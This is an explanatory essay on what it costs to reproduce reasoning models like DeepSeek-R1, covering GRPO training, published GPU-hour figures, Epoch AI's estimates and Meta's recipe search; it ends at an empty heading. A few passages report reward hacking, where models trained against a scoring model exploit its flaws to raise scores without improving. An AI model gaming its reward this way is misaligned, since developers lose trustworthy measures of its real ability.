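# Whether training cost or know-how is the real barrier to reproducing frontier reasoning models

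## What it takes to reproduce a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, DeepSeek-R1, with a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

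These are small sums for an industry whose leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so the expensive part may have been finding out what to do. If so, the barrier to copying a reasoning model is know-how, meaning both the recipe (data, rewards, loss function, numerical settings, infrastructure and the order of the training stages) and the unwritten skill needed to carry it out. The opposing view is that who keeps up still depends on computing power. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers make these models, what the costs include, and what counts as a copy.

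### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A base model like this has learned a lot of mathematics and code, but it does not reliably work through hard problems.

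Reinforcement learning supplies that habit. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the simplest version, which DeepSeek used for an experimental model called R1-Zero. The model receives a problem whose answer is already known and writes 16 separate attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and awards a point for success. A further reward goes to attempts that keep to the required layout. Nobody grades the steps in between. The algorithm then rates each attempt against its siblings:

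advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and, for simplicity, correctness is the only reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so, while keeping each update small. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length.

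The strength of the base model also matters under this formula. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal for favoring one attempt over another. A weak base model produces many such groups. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives this explanation for the finding that reinforcement learning works much better on base models that are already strong.

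Guo and colleagues name three ingredients for drawing reasoning out of a base model: hard questions, a reliable way of checking the answers, and enough computing power. The need for reliable checking limits this cheap method to mathematics, code and other fields with checkable answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it could not easily verify them. No dependable checker exists for writing. A second model can score the writing, but long training against those scores tends to produce text that exploits the scoring model's flaws and scores well without being better.

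R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through an argument, so DeepSeek added training stages for R1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

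### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, outsiders had little information about how to reproduce it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. It included charts showing that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation when answering. It also reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. The announcement did not describe the training data or the rewards. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought, and OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the original.

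On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1, DeepSeek announced a preview of R1 and claimed scores level with o1-preview, the early version of o1, on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. Within days, Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), an openly licensed model that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *QwQ* (2024), called "clearly inspired" by o1. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. With its release notice, the company published the weights (the trained parameters) and a technical report, under a licence that lets anyone build on the model and train others on its outputs.

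The next day, Nathan Lambert, who worked on open language models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that the field had until then lacked a founding paper on reasoning models. He saw the episode as confirming that technical recipes rarely protect a company for long, because the knowledge usually gets out through a proof of concept or a leak.

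The 130 days are counted from the announcement of o1. OpenAI had probably finished developing the model some time earlier, so the true lag was longer. DeepSeek also had relevant work to build on in September. It had introduced its reinforcement learning algorithm in earlier work on mathematics, and it was already developing a strong base model, which it released in December.

### The cost as a sum

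The price of a reasoning model has four parts:

**total cost = base model + final reinforcement learning run + experiment compute + staff and infrastructure**

The final training run produces the released model, and includes both training the base model and the final reinforcement learning run. Experiment compute is all other use of a developer's research chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count the following as experiment compute: trials at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas before committing to a large run, and training models that are never released.

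Published figures usually cover only part of the cost of reproducing a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) for the base model and the light training that turned it into a chatbot. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding the later reasoning training brings the total to just under $6 million, which still excludes experiment compute and staff.

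A year's pay for the core staff alone would come to several times the reported price of the reasoning training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of the R1 paper, names 18 core contributors and more than a hundred others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if all 18 core contributors earned junior salaries, a year of their work would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million.

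A follower, a company that tries to match the leaders afterwards, does not have to pay every part of this bill.

A follower can skip training a base model if someone else has published the weights of a good one under a licence that allows further training, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have. The published model must be strong enough, and finding a suitable one involves some luck. Lambert noted that nobody really knew which traits make a base model suitable for reasoning training. The follower also inherits the base model's weaknesses.

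Experiment compute is the part that knowledge can replace. A follower needs less of it when it learns the leader's findings through publications, rumours, or close study of a model's behaviour. Even knowing only that something works helps a follower decide where to concentrate its efforts. But some findings do not transfer from one base model to another. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from Ai2, explains that theory gives little guidance on the settings for reinforcement learning, so the team has to run several experiments for each base model. The team also had to search for settings when fine-tuning on examples. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting for one stage took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour.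 The team estimated $2.75 million for training the whole model, mostly for applying a recipe it had already worked out.

The final reinforcement learning run is harder to avoid, but a follower with access to a stronger model can replace some or all of it with distillation, which means training on that model's outputs.

The savings are smallest for staff and infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires a system that generates attempts, checks them and then updates the parameters, all while holding several models in memory. A company can rent the chips and use open-source code, but it still needs people who can keep the system running. DeepSeek's first report on R1 was of limited help with this. Lambert regretted that it gave no details of the training data or the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and he considered the data crucial.

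### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Whether cost or know-how is the real barrier depends on what a follower wants to reproduce. It may want to match a model's scores on a few benchmarks, or its broad capability, including everything those benchmarks don't measure. Or it may want to match the current frontier, which keeps advancing.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It uses the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

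| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (rating) | programming contests | 2061 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical code editing | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek had reproduced o1's performance on competition mathematics. It already had a strong base model, and the remaining training was cheap, so its main barrier had been know-how.

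In the bottom row, SimpleQA, R1 trails o1 by 17 points, and most of that gap seems to have existed before either company began its reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model as R1, scored 24.9%. R1 scored only about five points higher, compared with a 40-point improvement over V3 on AIME, so reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's mathematics but added little to its store of facts. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI assumes to be the model underneath o1, scored 38.2% on SimpleQA. To close the gap, a follower would have to go back to pre-training, the largest item in DeepSeek's published costs. The gap in code editing probably comes from the reasoning training rather than the base model, since DeepSeek attributed it to a shortage of reinforcement learning data for software engineering.

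R1 was already behind the frontier when it was released. OpenAI had shown o3, the successor to o1, though it was not yet generally available, and Lambert judged that OpenAI was probably still ahead. To catch up, a follower would have had to improve faster than OpenAI, and reproducing o1 cheaply does not show that it could.

### Two positions

Both competing positions come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, which published them about two weeks apart in spring 2026.

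Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies they examined. The rest went to experiments and other development work. They reason that if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. However, they think three companies are too few to show whether followers actually save money this way.

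The other position is that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. Its answer is "probably not", though it admits that the evidence is thin. Rich companies invent and copy too, and training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The paper accepts that several companies followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

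## How much the final reinforcement learning run costs

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's reasoning training until September 2025, eight months after it released the model, when it gave a figure of $294,000. Epoch AI had already estimated the cost at about $1 million from the technical details in DeepSeek's papers. That was fairly close for an outside estimate, but it resulted from two much larger errors that mostly cancelled out. Examining those errors helps explain where the money in such a run goes.

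### The training loop

With the settings that Guo and colleagues list for R1-Zero, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The system draws 512 questions from the training set.
2. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, 8,192 in all. It writes them one token at a time, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer (65,536 late in the run).
3. Programs score every answer, and the algorithm normalises the scores within each group of 16 into advantages.
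4. The system shuffles the 8,192 answers into 16 batches of 512 and updates the model's parameters once per batch. It then discards the answers, and the updated model starts on new questions.

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates therefore took 650 rounds.

DeepSeek had introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each update it tries to raise the average of this quantity over the answers in the batch:

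**min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D**

Here A is the advantage. The ratio r is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, so r starts each round at 1 and drifts over the 16 updates. The clip function removes the incentive to push r outside a band around 1, which stops a few answers from changing the model too much in one round. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and refreshed the reference copy every 400 updates, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

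The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network that predicts how well each answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. It also saves some tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO and came close only after careful tuning.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In January 2025 Epoch AI turned this loop into a sum. The amount of arithmetic, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is roughly

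**updates × questions per update × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8**

Only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters process each token, so only those count. The 8 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. Generating a token normally takes 2, a multiplication and an addition. DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism, which looks back over the text so far, uses unusually many operations and adds about 2 more once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. Training on the token then takes another 4.

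R1's first paper left several of the other numbers out. Epoch AI read about 8,000 updates and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens from the paper's charts. For the batch it fell back on *DeepSeekMath* and assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. It called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. The result was

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

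Estimating the cost from the amount of computation also requires assuming a utilisation rate, the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Epoch AI had calculated that DeepSeek reached about 23% when it trained the base model. At the same rate, the reinforcement learning would need about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Epoch AI checked this estimate in two ways. First, it compared the estimate with what DeepSeek charged for V3's output at the time. The run would produce about 2 trillion tokens, which would have cost $2.2 million at the full price of $1.10 per million tokens, or $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. Second, it calculated how long the run would take. If each update had to wait for a 4,000-token answer, and the model wrote 50 tokens a second, the run would last seven or eight days, which seemed reasonable. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its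 estimate for all of R1's training after the base model, and thought it equally likely to be too high or too low.

### The published bill

The supplement to DeepSeek's paper gives the costs in three parts, all on Nvidia's H800 chip, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market:

| Item | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
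| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × about 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek spent more than two thirds of the money on R1-Zero, an experimental model whose outputs it then used to make the first training examples for R1.

Some accounts of the cost give figures that don't match the $294,000 total. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* lists 648 chips instead of 512, which would have brought the total to about 185,000 GPU-hours and $370,000. This is almost certainly a copying error. The DeepSeek-R1 paper writes the number as 64 times 8, with an asterisk for the multiplication sign, and dropping the asterisk leaves 648. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a cluster with eight chips per machine, so 64 machines hold 512. CTV News, carrying a Reuters story on the $294,000, leaves out the larger run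 and mentions 512 chips and 80 hours, which would cost only $82,000.

In its later work on research spending, Epoch AI assumes that renting a GPU costs between $1.50 and $3 per hour, which would put the cost of R1's reasoning training between $220,000 and $440,000.

### Where the estimate went wrong

DeepSeek has since published its settings, so only the length of the answers remains uncertain, because Guo and colleagues plot the average without stating it. Epoch AI's reading of 4,000 tokens covers roughly the first 8,000 updates. Answers became much longer when DeepSeek raised the length limit at update 8,200. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, found that the finished R1-Zero averaged 11,000 tokens on them. If the last 2,200 updates averaged about the same, the average for the whole run was about 5,500 tokens.

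| | Epoch AI's estimate | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | about 5,500 |
| Tokens in total | 2.1 trillion | 29 billion |
| Arithmetic (FLOP) | 6 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Utilisation | 23% (assumed) | 1.6% (implied) |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

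R1-Zero's training took about a seventieth of the computation that Epoch AI had estimated. Most of the difference probably comes from a misreading of one phrase. *DeepSeekMath* gives a "training batch size" of 1,024, which Epoch AI took to mean 1,024 questions, each with 64 answers. But for R1-Zero, DeepSeek describes 32 questions with 16 answers each as a batch size of 512, which is the number of answers. If the *DeepSeekMath* figure is also the number of answers, that batch held only 16 questions, and the misreading alone made Epoch AI's estimate 64 times too high.

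With the right batch size, the estimate would have been too low, and by more than the original was too high. At 23% utilisation, 9 × 10²¹ FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours and costs $14,000, whereas DeepSeek reported $202,000 for R1-Zero. The chips were therefore doing useful arithmetic at only about 1.6% of their peak speed. Changing the assumed average answer length makes little difference, giving 1.2% for 4,000 tokens and 2.9% for 10,000. In January, Epoch AI had considered a utilisation of 5% and thought it unrealistically low. It later assumed 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, measured against a lower peak speed, and R1-Zero reached only about 2.4% by that measure.

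The main reason is probably that the model has to write its own training material. In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. But a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the round can't finish until the longest answer has finished. If at least one of the 8,192 answers in each round ran to the length limit, and the model wrote at the 50 tokens a second that Epoch AI cites for DeepSeek's public service, waiting for the longest answers would have taken 143 of the run's 198 hours. The chips had little other work to do during that time, because each started a round with only 16 answers and had fewer as the short ones finished.

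DeepSeek's description of its system mostly lists ways to reduce this waiting. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, which speeds up the longest answers. Running submitted code against tests is also slow, so the system does it while the chips are busy with other work. Between phases, the system moves models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next phase. A lab that copied the algorithm but not this engineering would need more chip time for the same result, and one with better engineering could have paid less than DeepSeek did.

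The low utilisation is also some evidence against the suspicion, common in early 2025, that DeepSeek was hiding the true cost. No outsider has audited the GPU-hours, but the published settings require so little computation that the reported total is, if anything, surprisingly high.

### Compared with pre-training

Pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added less than 4% to that. It used less GPU time than teaching DeepSeek-V3 to handle longer documents, which took 119,000 GPU-hours. Measured in arithmetic operations, the reinforcement learning was only about 0.3% of pre-training.

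The pre-training figure has held up well. DeepSeek reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for all 14.8 trillion. That is just under two months on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Epoch AI's pre-training formula, 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, gives a total of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B used around twice as much compute and performs considerably worse, a difference Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek's better model design.

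Epoch AI found it harder to explain why the run had cost so much, given how little arithmetic it needed. DeepSeek-V3 consists largely of "experts", blocks of parameters of which each token uses only a few, and in training these sit on different chips. Every token must therefore travel to its experts and back in layer after layer. Epoch AI calculated that the outward trips alone would take 11 days if they all used the slower network between machines. With the return trips and the learning pass included, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by restricting each token to experts on at most four machines. The base model was therefore cheap partly because of know-how, which matters to any follower that wants to train its own.

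### What the figures leave out

The $294,000 covers the runs that led directly to R1. DeepSeek first tested its method on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and it says the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up. The cost breakdown doesn't include these trials or any failed full-size attempts.

The cost of the final run also excludes some of the preparation. DeepSeek trained one model to score helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to score safety, on 106,000 labelled examples. It had an earlier chatbot write test cases for thousands of programming problems. Human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, then checked the examples a model produced by imitating their rewrites. None of this needs many chips, but DeepSeek had to work out how to do it correctly before the final run could start.

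The base model's reported cost also leaves out an earlier model that helped train it. According to the V3 report, DeepSeek finished its chatbot by training it on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, so some version of R1 existed by December 2024. DeepSeek then used the finished V3 to clean up training examples for the R1 that it released. Unless R1's reported cost includes the run that produced the early version, neither figure covers it.

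The final run can also be hard to separate from the search for settings. For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 reports about nine days for all training after the base model, including repeated runs to find settings. Testing intermediate versions took a larger share of the computing than in pre-training because reasoning models write such long answers. It is unclear from DeepSeek's table whether its GPU-hours include such tests.

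### Growth since R1

The final run soon became more expensive. When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a chart indicating that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI concludes that the chart almost certainly covers only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on it used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training could hardly have scored that high.

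OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, so the starting point is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI used its old estimate for R1 as a guide to o1. The correction to that estimate suggests that o1 may have started from a lower base than Epoch AI assumed, though OpenAI's methods could have been quite different.

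Among companies that publish their figures, the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning remained modest for a while. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours on it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, nearly the same as DeepSeek's total for R1. Epoch AI converted this to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, which looks at least ten times too high if Nvidia's chips were idle as much as DeepSeek's. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a much smaller model, had only 90 updates, and Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as its pre-training. Both models had first been trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so they show how little reinforcement learning a follower can manage with, but are weaker evidence of how much a leader needs.

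MiniMax, another Chinese company, used 512 H800 chips for three weeks to train MiniMax-M1, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The run took 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $530,000, 1.8 times as much as R1's reasoning training.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went much further. In July 2025 it launched Grok 4 with a chart of the compute behind recent generations of the model, which suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used as much as pre-training. xAI trained the model in a data centre with 200,000 chips, about 400 times as many as DeepSeek had used for R1. So within six months of R1's release, at least one frontier developer was running reinforcement learning on a scale that a follower with a few hundred chips could not attempt.

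Before Grok 4, Epoch AI had pointed out that if reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also said that suitable training problems might be in short supply.

### How much the extra computing buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use computing power. He starts from OpenAI's two charts for o1, which use logarithmic scales for compute. One plots the model's AIME score against the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer, which depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes. Increasing the answering compute a hundredfold raises the score from about 20%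 to 80%, while the same increase in training raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

The training line is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly agrees, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which is what the rule predicts for a model with ten times the training.

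According to Ord, scaling reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first despite such poor returns, because it started from very little compute and added little to the total cost. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, or by 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point, and expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling became expensive. By Ord's rough figures, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

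R1's costs suggest that spending on reinforcement learning could catch up with spending on pre-training even sooner than FLOP counts imply. Ord's cost figures measure compute, but developers pay for chip time. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 0.3% as much arithmetic as pre-training but nearly 4% as much chip time, because the chips were idle for so much of it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough tokens, paying for the tokens is often more efficient. But it argues that the data are too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes that Ord read off a handful of points in a company's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small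 part of the cost, so the early models may be a poor guide to what is possible. In one set of experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute.

Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, but notes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of smaller, cheaper models.

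The objection about thin data seems right, but it also applies to Epoch AI's counterexample, since nobody has shown publicly that the steeper slope holds at the scale of o3 or Grok 4. The slope still matters to companies trying to catch up. If Ord's slope is correct, a company with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning compute can reach the same scores by having its model write about three times as many tokens, which saves on training but makes every answer more expensive. If a better method can double the slope, the climb from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times, and a company that doesn't know the method would need 100 times as much compute as one that does.

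## What the recipe consists of and how it is found

How much a model gains from more reinforcement learning depends on the recipe. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta to find out which parts of the recipe matter. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of its attempts that were correct, on 1,000 others.

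The team first changed one part of the method at a time, then combined the best-performing choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. All the parts came from earlier publications. The 400,000 hours therefore went to choosing among known methods, which is closer to what a lab following others' work has to do than to inventing new methods.

### The choices

The developer first decides what earns a reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave correctness and layout equal weight. For R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought in the right language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores. It also rewarded helpfulness, as judged by a second model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained for longer against such a judge, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at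 programming contests.

The loss function turns rewards into changes to the parameters. GRPO and its popular variant DAPO clip the probability ratio, so a token whose ratio leaves the permitted band can stop contributing to learning. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits the weight of such a token but still uses it for learning. In Meta's tests, CISPO reached a much higher pass rate than DAPO and needed less tuning. CISPO limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave practically the same result, whereas moving the upper edge of DAPO's band changed the best score the model could reach.

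A third loss function, GSPO, calculates one ratio for the whole answer. It did almost as well as CISPO, but only after the team raised one setting to at least ten times the value recommended in the original paper. Some GSPO runs also collapsed partway through. The team could recover the 8-billion-parameter model by restarting from an earlier copy, but this failed on a larger model. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug but found none.

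A change to numerical precision was much smaller but had a large effect. Developers usually run one program that writes answers quickly and another that trains the model. The two programs hold the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The loss function then treats these rounding differences as real changes in the model. MiniMax found that the problem was worst in the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there in both programs. When Meta's team added the fix to its starting recipe, the estimated ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix is easy to apply for anyone who knows about it, but someone first had to work out that rounding was causing the problem.

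Filtering determines which questions the model keeps practising on. ScaleRL excludes a question from an update if all 16 attempts at it earn the same reward. It permanently removes any question the model answers correctly at least 90% of the time, because a question that has become easy usually stays easy. Both filters raised the pass rate the model eventually reached.

Length control deals with answers that run past the token limit before reaching a conclusion. In Meta's experiments, training usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers did this, and it did not recover on its own. ScaleRL interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with an instruction to stop thinking and answer. The team also tried deducting points for long answers, which worked no better.

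The last major choice is how to run generation and training in parallel. R1-Zero's training alternated between the two, which left many chips idle until the longest answers were finished. Meta's team instead had 64 chips generating answers continuously while 16 others trained on them. After each update, the generation chips receive the new parameters, even in the middle of an answer, so part of an answer may come from an outdated version of the model. The training chips pause if they get eight updates ahead. This method reached about the same pass rate as alternating, with considerably less compute.

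Other choices hardly mattered. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results, and so did having the model write 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per question with the total per update held fixed. A developer can learn that these choices matter little only by running the experiments or reading about someone else's.

Even a published setting can be copied incorrectly. Khatri and colleagues at Meta tested a recipe they labelled "DeepSeek", which became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. They clipped the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.2. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clip setting of 10 for R1, which takes effect only when a token has become more than 11 times as likely. DeepSeek warns that too low a value harms performance and too high a value can cause instability. The two teams' models also differed greatly in size, so the Meta result is weak evidence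 about how DeepSeek's own recipe behaves in a long run.

### Two dead ends at DeepSeek

If training rewards only the final answer, an attempt with one slip near the end gets as little reward as nonsense. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried to fix this with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why scoring individual reasoning steps during training wasn't worthwhile. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow at scale. Third, the model learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer, which takes more compute and complicates the whole system. DeepSeek found such a scorer useful for picking the best of several finished answers, but not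 worth the extra compute in large-scale training.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead. The model divided an answer into parts and explored different continuations of each, while a second model estimated which were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers that the search found, and repeated the process. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek limited how many the model could explore from each point, which tended to make the search settle on mediocre solutions. The second model, which guided every step, was also hard to train well. Searching could improve a finished model's answers, but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

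DeepSeek did not publish the cost of either attempt, so outsiders cannot compare it with the $294,000 for the successful runs. Both attempts were more complicated than the method that worked, because each needed an additional model and a way to train it. Both were reasonable ideas, and DeepSeek had to build enough of each system to discover its problems.

DeepSeek described these failures, which gave other developers a reason to try the simple method first. It also warned that the failures don't prove the approaches unworkable. A failed experiment is harder to learn from than a successful one, because the fault may lie in the idea or in how the team carried it out.

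### The cost of a systematic search

The Meta study does report how much compute a search used. The team tested individual choices in trials of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and extended the trials that remained stable. It then ran the combined recipe three times, and seven more times with one choice changed back, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run and 160,000 in total. Finally, it tested the recipe in larger runs of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

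The paper doesn't make clear whether the total of more than 400,000 hours includes the 100,000-hour run. The abstract gives the total for the whole study, which could include that run. The introduction gives it for the experiments the team used to design the recipe, with individual runs of up to 16,000 hours, and contrasts these with the 100,000-hour run. This suggests that the 100,000 hours are additional.

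| | Search (GPU-hours) | Largest run (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total excludes the largest run | 400,000 | 100,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Total includes the largest run | 300,000 | 100,000 | 3 to 1 |

Either way, the team used at least three quarters of the compute for work other than the largest run. Some of the other large runs are hard to classify as search or execution, because they checked whether a finished recipe also worked with longer answers or a bigger model. If the 400,000 hours cover only the smaller experiments, the 240,000 left after the ten long runs would be enough for about 60 short trials.

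At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, Meta's 400,000 hours would cost $800,000. The real figure is probably higher, because Meta used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which cost more. DeepSeek's entire reasoning training for R1 took 147,000 hours on older chips, so choosing a good recipe for a small model took more chip time than the reasoning training of a model with over 80 times as many parameters.

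Developers who read the paper can skip most of this search, which is strong evidence that know-how was the expensive part. But the ratio depends on the size of the final run. If a developer had used the same findings for a run of 4 million hours, the search would have taken only a tenth as many hours as the run. On the other hand, the total understates the cost of the know-how, because it leaves out what MiniMax and others spent inventing the methods that Meta's team compared.

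### Ceiling and efficiency

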